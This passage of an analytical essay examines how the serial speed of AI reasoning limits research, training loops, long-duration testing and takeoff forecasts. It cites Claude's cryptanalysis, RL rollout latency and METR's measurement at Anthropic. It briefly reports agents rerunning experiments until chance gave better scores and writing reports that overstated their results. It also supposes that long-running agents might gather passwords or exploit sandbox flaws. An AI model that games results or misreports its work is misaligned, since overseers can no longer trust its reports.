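- It would have worked 4.2 times as many hours a week.
- Running agents in parallel got the text written 14.5 times sooner than one agent could have, compared with a gain of three for a team of three engineers. The agents' advantage from parallel work was therefore about 4.8 times.

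On these figures, the agents needed about 110,000 tokens for each hour of human work, more than twice what Dean's baseline implies. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because the token count includes reviews by separate copies of Claude that could run in parallel. Either way, very little of the 33 comes from one AI thinking faster than one person.

At that speed, a single chain could have written at most about 7 percent of the text in 11 days, so agents wrote nearly all of it in parallel. Sumner ran about 64 agents at once for much of the project. If 64 had been running throughout, each would have averaged only 11 tokens a second, so they spent most of their time reading, waiting or switched off.

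The delays often had mundane causes. One slow search could freeze the disk for minutes. Some tests took more than a minute, and others filled the disk and crashed the machine. In one false start, agents that shared a copy of the code began undoing each other's changes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the first complete draft took about two days and fixing the compiler errors took about 12 hours. Most of the remaining eight days went into getting the program to run, passing its tests on six platforms and cleaning up the code.

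Sumner spent about three hours planning with Claude before it wrote any code, and monitored the agents for most of the 11 days, changing their instructions when they went wrong. After the translation was merged into Bun's main code, the team fixed 19 known regressions and completed 11 rounds of security review. Nearly eight weeks after the merge, they had still not released the new code in a numbered version.

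The task suited AI unusually well, because the old program specified exactly what the new one should do and the tests made more than a million separate checks. The one-year estimate is also Sumner's own, and the team would never have done the project by hand.

### Breaking ciphers in a week

Cryptanalysis, the search for weaknesses in encryption and digital signature methods, is closer to open-ended research. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

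Nobody knows how long a person would have needed. Experts had reviewed HAWK over two years without finding the weakness, but we can infer little from that about how many hours they spent on it. At the $150 an hour that METR uses for a junior AI researcher, $100,000 would pay for about 670 hours of work. If a person could have found the weakness in that time, Mythos would have been 11 times faster for the same money.

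Several agents worked on the problem together, reviewing the literature, reasoning about the mathematics and running experiments. Anthropic doesn't report how much of the 60 hours went to each activity. At 50 tokens a second, a single chain of reasoning could reach at most about 11 million tokens in that time. The key idea came from two agents. One dismissed it too early, the other found a way to make it work, and they exchanged messages until they agreed. Adding agents may have helped by giving a good idea a second chance, even if it didn't produce the text any sooner.

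A researcher kept the project organised and suggested software for checking calculations, but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. The 60 hours seem to have been spread over a week. If so, the agents were idle for well over half of that week and made little use of their ability to work around the clock.

Anthropic gives more detail about a second result, on a weakened version of AES, the standard cipher for protecting data. Mythos made the best known attack 200 to 800 times faster. It produced a billion output tokens in about a week, or about 1,650 a second. One chain running at 50 tokens a second would take 231 days to produce that many, so at that speed about 33 chains must have been running at once on average. People intervened very little. At first the model kept responding that nothing was left to find, and a researcher had to push it to look for new ideas. The researcher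 sent only three substantive messages during the first days of the main search, mostly telling it to aim higher.

Checking the result took much longer than finding it. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. In total, people at Anthropic spent several hundred hours learning the necessary cryptography, validating the attack and writing the paper. If the search took one week and checking took four, an instant search would have made the whole project only 1.25 times faster. Experts would presumably have checked it faster. The HAWK attack was much easier to verify, because Anthropic could run it from start to finish.

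### Why successes overstate typical speed

People mostly learn how long an AI took when it succeeded at something remarkable. Suppose a laboratory sets agents to work on ten ciphers for 60 hours each and finds a major weakness in one. It may truthfully announce a discovery made in 60 hours, but that isn't a good estimate of how long an AI will need to break a given cipher, because nine of the ten searches failed. METR makes the same general point about reports of AI's contributions to optimization problems, which are biased towards successes.

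HAWK was also a favourable case. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, says that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics and extended a set of existing, well-known tools. Anthropic's later searches found attacks on several other ciphers, but some of the improvements were fairly limited.

A fairer test uses a task chosen before anyone knows whether the AI can do it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports such a test, in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent human paper that neither had seen. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments. That would last nearly 16 days on eight GPUs but less than two days on 64, so the budget doesn't determine the clock time.

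Neither agent came close to matching the human technique. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain, but it slowed training, and at similar training times it achieved only 15 percent. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. If an agent never completes a task, the time in the formula is infinite and the multiplier is zero, no matter how fast the agent generates tokens.

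The failures also took up people's time. Both agents reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both wrote reports that made their methods sound more successful than they were. Researchers had to check every result themselves. Two newer models still didn't fully match the human paper, even though they had probably seen it during training and so didn't need to come up with the idea.

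## Experiments, training and tests that must wait for long reasoning

When an AI researcher studies reasoning models, long reasoning delays the work twice. The researcher has to reason before it can design an experiment, and the experiment then has to wait while another model reasons. The second delay slows human researchers just as much. It occurs in training, when a model learns from its own attempts, and in testing.

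### The training loop

Developers teach models to reason mostly by reinforcement learning, which repeats one loop many times:

1. The current model attempts a batch of tasks, usually several times each. Each complete attempt is a rollout.
2. A program or another model scores every rollout.
3. The software adjusts the model's weights to make the text of better rollouts more likely and the text of worse ones less likely.
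4. The updated model attempts the next batch.

GRPO, a widely used method, compares each attempt with the average of all attempts at the same task. If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25, before some rescaling.

Training updates have to happen in sequence, because each batch should show what the model does well or badly now. Suppose a training run needs 2,000 updates, and each one waits for a new batch of rollouts. The run takes about 14 days if each batch takes ten minutes, and about 833 days if each takes ten hours. Extra chips would allow bigger batches but wouldn't make the next update happen sooner.

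Useful runs can be much shorter than 2,000 updates. At Alibaba, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (*QwenGyre*, 2026) trained a model with 2.4 trillion parameters to build whole software projects from written descriptions. Its score rose from 52.5 to 58.5 percent in 48 updates, which took 75 hours. At that pace, 2,000 updates would take about 130 days.

Rollouts already take most of the time in this kind of training. *Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025) measured shares of 63 to 87 percent in three training jobs, the highest for Kimi K2. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 50 to 80 percent, and *APRIL* (2025) puts the share above 90 percent.

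Generation takes up a larger share of training time as the reasoning gets longer. In *Libra*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) increased the length of rollouts from 1,000 tokens to 32,000. The time to generate a batch rose 95-fold, from 30 seconds to 2,850. The training computation rose only 3.9-fold, from 135 seconds to 527, because it can process the finished text in parallel.

### One slow rollout holds up the batch

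In synchronous training, the simplest arrangement, the model can't change until every rollout in the batch has finished. Suppose 99 percent of rollouts take one hour and 1 percent take ten. The average rollout takes only 1.09 hours. But a batch of 512, the size Wang and colleagues used, will include at least one ten-hour rollout 99.4 percent of the time, so nearly every update takes ten hours.

Real rollouts are about this uneven. Hu and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan found that the longest 1 percent of answers in mathematics and coding can be more than ten times as long as the median. In one of Qin and colleagues' jobs, a few very long groups of rollouts accounted for nearly half the generation time. In *TIDE*, Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write database queries. On one set of chips, 99 percent of the rollouts finished within 36 seconds, but the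 slowest took 157. Waiting for slow rollouts left chips idle for up to 30 percent of the run.

Some of this waste can be avoided without changing what the model learns from. Jacob and colleagues' system starts the training computation on finished rollouts while slow ones are still running, and delays only the weight update. It also gathers the remaining rollouts onto fewer chips. This makes training up to 1.36 times faster. Qin and colleagues' system splits rollouts into chunks that can move between chips, and drafts tokens by looking up phrases in other attempts at the same task. It generates rollouts up to twice as fast.

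These methods mostly put idle hardware to use. A batch can't finish before its longest chain of reasoning does, and drafting is the only technique they use that makes that chain finish sooner.

### Training on older attempts

Asynchronous training removes the wait by updating the model while older rollouts are still running, but some of the training data then comes from an out-of-date version of the model.

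Suppose every rollout takes ten hours, and training can use a rollout only if at most k updates have happened since it started. A company can then run k + 1 batches at once with staggered starts and update the model every 10/(k + 1) hours. This needs k + 1 times as many chips for generation as running one batch at a time. The table assumes that updates take no time.

| Largest permitted age of a rollout (updates) | Time between updates | Time for 2,000 updates |
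|---|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | 10 hours | 833 days |
| 1 | 5 hours | 417 days |
| 3 | 2.5 hours | 208 days |
| 8 | 67 minutes | 93 days |
| 128 | 5 minutes | 6.5 days |

So a company can buy its way out of most of the delay, provided that the model can learn from old enough data.

In practice developers keep the data fairly fresh. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific model, describes a rule that discards any rollout with a part more than three updates old. Hu and colleagues found that a model learned somewhat more slowly with a limit of three than with a limit of one. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, tried limits of up to eight on mathematics problems, and early learning was slowest at eight. A limit of eight may still shorten the run overall. If the model then needed 3,000 updates instead of 2,000, the run would take 139 days, a sixth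 of the synchronous time.

The greater danger is that training fails altogether. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, found that the standard version of GRPO collapsed after about 160 asynchronous updates. They fixed this with a correction for each token:

ratio = probability under the current model / probability under the model that wrote it

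If the old model gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the current one gives it 0.3, the ratio is 1.5, and the token counts 1.5 times as much. When the ratio falls outside a set range (0.7 to 6 in the mathematics experiments), the software ignores the token. With this correction, training stayed stable for about a thousand updates. But the correction only reweights what the old model wrote, so it can't show what the current model would have written instead. The more the model has changed, the more tokens the software is likely to ignore.

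*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that reproduced this result over ten days, with a person checking in once a day. At both model sizes the agent tested, training collapsed when the data was past a certain age, unless the agent applied the correction.

Other training methods may work with much older data. Evolution strategies make random changes to a model's weights and then shift the weights towards the changes that score best. *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports a test in which half of the data was fresh and the rest was up to 128 updates old. The model reached 66.4 percent, compared with 72.7 percent for synchronous training. If large reasoning models could learn this way from ten-hour rollouts, the last row of the table would be possible, but the company would need to run 129 batches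 at once.

### Measured speed-ups

Asynchronous training has so far brought modest gains. *Relax* (2026) cites a speed-up of up to 2.77 times for AReaL, an early asynchronous system. Hu and colleagues' system keeps several versions of the model running at once, so the version that starts a rollout also finishes it. It processed up to 2.12 times as many tokens a second as synchronous training in experiments, and ran two to four times faster in production. Li and colleagues matched the results of synchronous training with 47 percent less GPU time.

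Asynchronous training can be slower than synchronous training if a company divides its chips badly. Wang and colleagues compared three set-ups on their largest model. For 61 percent of the tasks, the slowest attempt took at least four hours.

| Set-up | Hours for 48 updates |
|---|---|
| Separate chips for rollouts and training, working at the same time | 135 |
| All chips generate rollouts, then all switch to training | 91 |
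| Small groups of chips switch to training as rollouts finish | 75 |

The first set-up did worst because its training chips had to wait for data and couldn't help generate it. The third made an update every 94 minutes on average, although most tasks took much longer than that. It could do this because it started some rollouts early and made several updates before replacing the model that generated the rollouts.

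Asynchronous training also tends to favour easy problems, because short rollouts finish first and fill the early batches. DeepSeek, which now uses asynchronous training for nearly all its reinforcement learning, deals with this partly by discarding some of the short rollouts that come back early, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Discarding the oldest data can make the bias worse, since rollouts on hard problems take the longest. Li and colleagues therefore penalise a rollout less for taking a long time if the model's probabilities for its text have changed little.

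Finished rollouts can also age while they wait for other attempts at the same task, because GRPO needs the whole group to calculate an average. In the production runs that *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes, uneven progress within groups contributed most to the age of the data. Hou and colleagues avoid this wait by making one attempt per task and training a second model, a critic, to predict the score, which replaces the group average as the baseline. With this method a small model scored 97.3 percent on AIME 2025, compared with 93.5 percent for GRPO with the same token correction. But a bad prediction pushes the model in the wrong direction, so they had to update the critic twice as often as the model.

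### Pausing, stopping and scoring early

A developer can also break up the rollouts. In what *APRIL* calls partial rollouts, the software pauses unfinished attempts when it has enough data for an update, saves them, and lets the updated model continue them. *Iris* (2026) describes a search agent trained this way. This keeps the unfinished work, but two or more versions of the model write one rollout, and the training has to correct for that. The new version also has to either reread the whole text or continue from the old version's cache, as DeepSeek's models do. Hu and colleagues avoid both problems by keeping old versions running, and their system was 1.18 times faster than partial rollouts on 64 GPUs.

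Pausing is harder when the rollout involves more than text. An agent may have programs running and files half written, and Wang and colleagues note that the closed software around many agents offers no general way to save all this and resume it later. Wang's team therefore keeps the agent running and switches only the chips that run its model. DeepSeek built its own sandbox system, which can save an agent's full state.

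Even where pausing works, it doesn't make the score arrive sooner. If a ten-hour attempt is scored only at the end, the model can't learn from it for at least ten hours.

Limiting the length of reasoning produces a score sooner. *TAILROLL* (2026) ends some slow rollouts early when the system determines that it has enough data. With these terminations capped at 5 percent, generation time on competition mathematics fell by 25 percent. Raising the cap to 10 percent lowered the model's scores and made generation slower than with no terminations, though the researchers didn't isolate the cause. Wang and colleagues reduce the loss from stopping early by scoring whatever work exists when time runs out, so an agent that has built most of a program still gets some credit.

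But a model that never works for more than four hours in training gets no practice at working for forty hours. Hu and colleagues argue that the longest rollouts are often the most valuable because they contain the most intricate reasoning. DeepSeek found that results on very long tasks kept improving as it raised the context limit to a million tokens. A strict limit may therefore save training time but produce a model that makes poor use of long runs.

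The remaining option is to reward steps along the way. If a developer can score a ten-hour task every hour, the model can learn from the first hour nine hours sooner. *Scaling to Long Horizons* (Taylor and Taylor, 2026) recommends critics for this because they can estimate how well an attempt is going before it ends. The paper's second reason for using critics is that a single score at the end gives a noisier training signal as rollouts get longer, since it doesn't show which of a million tokens deserve the credit.

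Intermediate rewards work well when progress is easy to see, as when a program passes more of its tests, but progress in research is often hard to see. A promising approach to a proof may fail at the last step, and a model rewarded for promising approaches may learn to produce text that only looks promising. The critic also has to learn from attempts with known outcomes, so at least some full-length rollouts must finish before it can be trained.

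### Which delays come from long reasoning

Long training runs existed before reasoning models, and most of their length does not come from chains of thought. DeepSeek pretrained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens in batches of about 100 million, or roughly 447,000 sequential updates. At ten seconds per update, a figure chosen only for illustration, the run would take 52 days. No update has to wait for a model to generate text, because the text for every batch exists before training starts. More chips can also make each update faster, up to a point.

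Tools also cause delays within reinforcement learning. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the time coding agents spend setting up sandboxes and running commands, excluding text generation. Small delays at each step add up over many rollouts. According to Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, developers are likely to move towards scientific and robotics tasks, where feedback can take hours or days.

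We can separate these causes by imagining that the model writes instantly. Pretraining would take as long as before, and so would a laboratory experiment that needs two days. A ten-hour mathematics rollout with an automatic checker would take almost no time. Such rollouts benefit fully from the faster chips described earlier. Going from 68 to 750 tokens a second would cut the synchronous run of 833 days to about 76.

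### Testing a model that works for a month

Developers have to test a model as well as train it. In the Stanford slides, Brown writes that the only way to know for sure how a model will behave after a month is to run it for a month. Money is a minor obstacle for a single run. At 50 tokens a second, a model would write 130 million tokens in a month, which would cost about $6,500 at GPT-6 Astra's standard output price. Running a hundred of these tests in parallel would cost $650,000 and still take a month.

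Testers who need only an estimate can extrapolate from shorter runs, but the same results can fit very different forecasts. Suppose a model solves 10 percent of a set of hard problems in one hour, 20 percent in three, 30 percent in nine and 40 percent in 27. Each tripling of the time adds 10 points. A month is three more triplings, so the model would reach 70 percent if the trend continued. It could instead stay at 40 percent, just as agents stopped improving within a day on the two-week coding contest, or its score could jump suddenly if the hardest problems need an idea that it reaches only after a week.

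Extrapolation is even weaker for behaviour, because a trend line through the first 27 hours contains no information about situations that haven't come up yet. An agent in its fourth week may be working from summaries of summaries, and may have lost an instruction it followed reliably on the first day. It may also have collected passwords or found a flaw in its sandbox.

Running many tests at once helps with rare events that can happen at any time. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deleting something important on any given day. Testers who run 3,000 one-day tests at once have a 95 percent chance of seeing it happen at least once within a day. If the model does this only after three weeks of work, they won't see it in one-day tests, no matter how many they run.

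Testers can study situations that arise late in a long run with less computation by saving the run partway through and copying it. They might let one agent work for 20 days, save its text, files and running programs, and start a hundred copies from that point. One more day then gives them a hundred examples of the 21st day. But all the copies share one history. If the agent chose a safe project in its first week, every copy inherits that choice, and a hundred results may be little more informative than a few.

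Testers could also start the next model from an earlier model's saved midpoint at day 20, without waiting 20 days. As with training on old rollouts, though, the new model wouldn't have written that text or made those choices, so the test shows how it continues another model's work. It might also recognise that the work isn't its own and behave differently. Testers can still learn, for example, whether the new model follows a dangerous plan that it finds in its notes, but they learn little about whether it would have made the plan.

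### Safety tests before release

According to Brown's slides, tests for catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, typically have budgets below $100, while a state could easily spend $10 million. At Astra's price, $100 buys 2 million output tokens, which a single chain takes 11 hours to generate. Ten million dollars buys 200 billion tokens, more than OpenAI's agents used for the Navier–Stokes proof. An attacker with that budget would run many agents in parallel, and testers with the same budget could do the same. Developers could therefore close this part of the gap by choosing to spend more, without waiting longer.

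Brown proposes that safety tests project what a model could do with more test-time compute. He adds that a capability costing $1 million today might cost $100 next year, so an expensive test now can show what many people will be able to afford later. The time a task takes may not fall nearly as fast as its price.

The delay itself is harder to avoid. Suppose a company plans to release a model six weeks after finishing it, and expects customers to run it for a month at a time. One full-length test leaves two weeks to study the results. If the test reveals a problem and the company retrains the model, it can't be sure from the first test how the new version will behave, and a second full test would delay the release by at least two weeks. A company racing competitors will be tempted to rely on short tests instead.

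The company could also release the model with a limit on how long it may run. After a week of testing, customers could run it for up to a week, and the company could raise the limit as longer tests finish. Most users could start at once, since few tasks need a month. But the limit has to cover the whole task across sessions, or a customer could get around it by starting a new session every week from the last one's saved notes and files. The company would also have to apply the limit to its own researchers, who may start using a model well before its release and have the most reason to run it for a long time.

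## What limits on serial speed do to takeoff forecasts

The speed of takeoff depends on the pace of the whole research process. A typical cycle of AI research consists of choosing an idea, writing the code, running an experiment and deciding what to try next. The effect of slow reasoning depends on how much of the cycle is spent thinking, and is very small if researchers spend most of it waiting for experiments.

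### Amdahl's law for a research cycle

Suppose AI takes over the thinking in a cycle, including writing code, while the experiments take as long as before. Amdahl's law then gives the speed-up of the whole cycle. The shares in the table are illustrations, not measurements.

| Share of the cycle spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 5 times faster | If it is 30 times faster | If it is instant |
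|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 1.47 | 1.63 | 1.67 |
| 80 percent | 2.8 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 95 percent | 4.2 | 12.2 | 20 |

If a forecaster assumes that AIs think 30 times faster than people, but they are only five times faster, the size of the error depends on how much of the research cycle is thinking. At 40 percent, the forecaster overestimates the pace of research by about a tenth, and at 95 percent, by a factor of three. Mathematics with an automatic proof checker is probably close to the 95 percent case, while a team that tests ideas with training runs lasting weeks is closer to 40 percent.

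Kwa applies the same kind of bound to programming. If engineers spend half their time on work other than coding, and extra code is useless without more of that work, faster coding can at most double the amount of code. A company that more than doubles its code output must have sped up the other work too, or be writing code it wouldn't have bothered with before.

The share of each research cycle spent thinking shrinks as AI thinks faster. If thinking starts at 95 percent of the cycle, it takes up only 39 percent of the shorter cycle once it is 30 times faster, so further speedups in thinking help much less.

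In research on reasoning models, though, experiments take time partly because the model being studied has to generate tokens. Suppose an automated researcher spends 40 percent of its time on its own reasoning, 40 percent waiting for the model it is studying to finish reasoning, and 20 percent on everything else. Generating all these tokens 11 times faster, the speedup reported for GPT-5.6 Sol on wafers, would make the whole cycle 3.7 times as fast. If only the researcher's own reasoning sped up, the cycle would be 1.6 times as fast. Serial speed therefore matters more to this kind of research than the researcher's own reasoning time would suggest.

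### Fewer fast copies or many slow ones

A company with a fixed stock of chips can choose how fast its AI researchers think, at the price of having fewer of them. A simple way to compare the options is

pace = speed × copies^λ

where λ is the parallel-labour exponent. Under Steinhardt's rule, using a kth of the chips' arithmetic capacity makes each copy k² times as fast and cuts total output by a factor of k. The number of copies is total output divided by speed, so it falls by k³. The pace of research changes by a factor of

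k² / k^(3λ) = k^(2 − 3λ)

Research speeds up whenever λ is below 2/3. With k = 2, each copy thinks four times as fast, but the company has an eighth as many copies. Research then goes 1.4 times as fast as before if λ = 0.5, and 24 percent slower than before if λ = 0.8.

At both values of λ used in the takeoff models, about 0.5 and 0.6, running fewer, faster copies speeds up research, but only until delays between chips prevent any further increase in speed. In Steinhardt's example, the starting speed is 1,400 tokens a second, and these delays would cap it at about 4,000. That limits k to 1.7, so at λ = 0.5 research speeds up by at most 30 percent.

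Real systems pay much more for speed than the rule implies. For any trade between speed and copies, the two options are equally good when

λ = log(gain in speed) / log(factor by which copies fall)

and a smaller λ favours speed. The table applies this to trades from Steinhardt's rule, Dean's forecast for AI 2027 and SemiAnalysis's benchmarks. Like the calculation above, it is an illustration. It treats λ as constant and ignores experiments.

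| Trade on fixed hardware | Gain in speed | Copies fall by a factor of | Speed wins if λ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, 45 to 230 tokens a second | 5.1 | 5.9 | 0.92 |
| Steinhardt's rule, k = 2 | 4 | 8 | 0.67 |
| Dean, 45 to 1,350 tokens a second | 30 | 440 | 0.56 |
| GB300, 93 to 162 tokens a second | 1.7 | 4 | 0.40 |
| B200, 125 to 250 tokens a second | 2 | 10 | 0.31 |
| GB200, 125 to 250 tokens a second | 2 | 44 | 0.18 |

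At λ = 0.5, doubling the speed of a company's automated researchers from 125 to 250 tokens a second on the GB200 system would slow its research to less than a third of its former pace. So if the takeoff models are right about λ, automated researchers on this kind of hardware will mostly run at around 100 tokens a second. A forecast that has them running at thousands of tokens a second assumes either better hardware or inefficient use of it.

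The answer changes if λ falls as the workforce grows, as it does when the work has a fixed critical path. In the earlier example of a project that cooperation can speed up at most fivefold, λ is only 0.13 when going from ten agents to a hundred. At that value, speed is the better choice in every trade in the table. A company might therefore run most of its agents slowly and keep a few very fast ones for the steps that the others are waiting for.

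### A ceiling on useful researchers

A constant λ also implies that research can go arbitrarily fast with enough researchers. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues that this is implausible, although the standard growth models used to study automated research all assume it. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology", and counts Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents among them. In his model, either the number of researchers or the technology for using them together limits progress, whichever is scarcer.

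He sees at least two reasons for a ceiling in AI research. First, experiments have serial depth, meaning that some steps must wait for earlier ones, and only advances such as faster chips shorten those steps. Second, researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they produce. A company can't avoid these limits by trying every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters were a single bit, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, and a device that stored them all would be too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

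Trammell expects automation to raise the ceiling a great deal at first, because copies of a model are easier to coordinate than people. After that, the outcome depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the standard models' conclusions survive.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technological frontier advances, progress still explodes, but more slowly.
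- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

A made-up example shows how much these cases differ. Suppose the first doubling of AI capability takes 12 months, and each doubling makes the next one twice as hard and quadruples the supply of AI researchers. Depending on the case, the number of researchers the company can use productively quadruples, triples or only doubles with each doubling of capability.

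| Doubling | Usable researchers quadruple | Usable researchers triple | Usable researchers double |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Third | 3 | 5.3 | 12 |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 3.6 | 12 |
| Total | 22.5 | 28.9 | 48 |

Trammell thinks that in the past a lack of researchers usually held technology back more than the difficulty of using them together. If so, historical data contain little information about the ceiling. Forecasters such as Davidson and Houlden infer the chance of an explosion partly from how quickly software has improved relative to the effort behind it. On Trammell's account, slow improvement relative to effort would still count against an explosion, but fast improvement would not be enough to predict one.

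### The time for one trip around the loop

In the fastest column, the tenth doubling would take 17 hours. A company could hardly train and test a new model in that time, let alone wait for one to finish a week of reasoning. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by Forethought, shows that growth can head for infinity at a definite date only if the generation time, the time for one trip around the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. Otherwise, progress may still accelerate for a while, but probably only until the generation time stops shrinking.

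Serial reasoning, among other things, could set a minimum time between one AI model and the next. If each new model has to pass a month-long test before it helps build its successor, a company can complete at most 12 rounds a year, however many copies of the model it runs.

Even with a minimum generation time, capability could grow enormously. If each loop took a month and doubled capability, capability would grow 4,096-fold in a year. If each loop took six months, it would grow only fourfold, so a minimum generation time affects a forecast mainly through its length. The paper's author doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become literally infinite, so ruling out the asymptote is a stronger objection to the equations than to the forecasters' views.

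### Ways around the limit

AIs with better judgement need fewer experiments. Suppose a research programme takes 20 experiments in a row, each lasting three days, or 60 days in total. An AI that chooses well enough to need only five experiments finishes in 15 days, though no experiment runs any faster. Amdahl's law doesn't limit this gain, because skipping an experiment saves both the thinking time and the waiting time. But good choices may need long chains of reasoning. The programme takes 20 days if the AI thinks for one day before each of the five experiments, and 60 days again if it thinks for nine.

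Trammell accepts that AIs may develop better judgement much faster than people do, and that this could accelerate research without adding researchers. He also expects companies to eventually make their AIs more varied, so that copies no longer share the same biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

AI can also speed up its own reasoning. Automated engineers can shorten the delays between chips, train models to write less, and design better hardware. Software changes can take effect within days, so some of these gains would arrive during a takeoff. New chips take much longer because they have to be manufactured. If the total available speed-up is 100 to 200 times, as estimated earlier, these improvements would raise the limit on serial speed substantially, but ever-longer reasoning chains could still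 cancel the gain.

Experiments could measure the current ceiling. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. If ten agents made three times as much progress as one, a hundred made five times as much, and a thousand made barely more than that, the ceiling for this problem would be around a hundred agents. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how quickly the ceiling rises.

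Bigger teams reach harder problems sooner, so their returns would diminish even if they cooperated perfectly. Experimenters could better distinguish this effect from imperfect cooperation by timing how long teams of different sizes take to reach the same result.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave forecasters a measurement to compare with these theories. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises it. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use.

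The main public figure comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

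METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but cites no decisive evidence for this (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

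METR found no obvious bottlenecks to further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Readers can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and quotes the company as saying it did so to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders therefore don't know whether METR considered the time that reasoning takes, or how it expected that time to change.

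Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

### How much faster the researchers must be

If progress has doubled, the people and AIs doing the research must have become much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment. Her argument has three steps:

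1. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If software used to contribute half of it and compute grows as before, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If it contributed two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
2. Better software requires both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and the company has no extra compute for experiments, labour has to rise by the square of the gain in software, or 4 to 9 times.
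3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour over time. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is ten times.

Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about 12 times in their own work. Cotra compares this to each researcher experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside. She stresses that it isn't like giving each researcher a team of ten, and doubts that any amount of hiring could have given Anthropic the same gain.

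Cotra's estimate measures the combined effect of speed, numbers and skill, so it is consistent with almost any serial speed for a single chain of reasoning. A single AI need not reason ten times faster than a person, because an engineer who directs many slow agents may also get ten days' work done in a day, as the Bun translation showed on a much larger scale.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects to the assumption about compute in step 2. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing for experiments, which is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

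pace of software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

A company needs 6.5 times as much labour to multiply this pace by 2.8 through labour alone. If it increases compute in the same proportion as labour, it needs only 2.8 times as much of both. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. If so, AI has sped up Anthropic's researchers far less than Cotra estimates, and the measurement covers even less of the range where a limit on reasoning speed might appear.

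Reasoning models may explain part of the acceleration in AI capabilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, and attributed this to reasoning models. Longer reasoning has so far coincided with faster progress, during a period when most reasoning chains took minutes or hours.

### The forecasts of November 2026

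Five days after the assessment, the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate from METR's figures that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. This is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Under their most aggressive model, from August, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4 percent.

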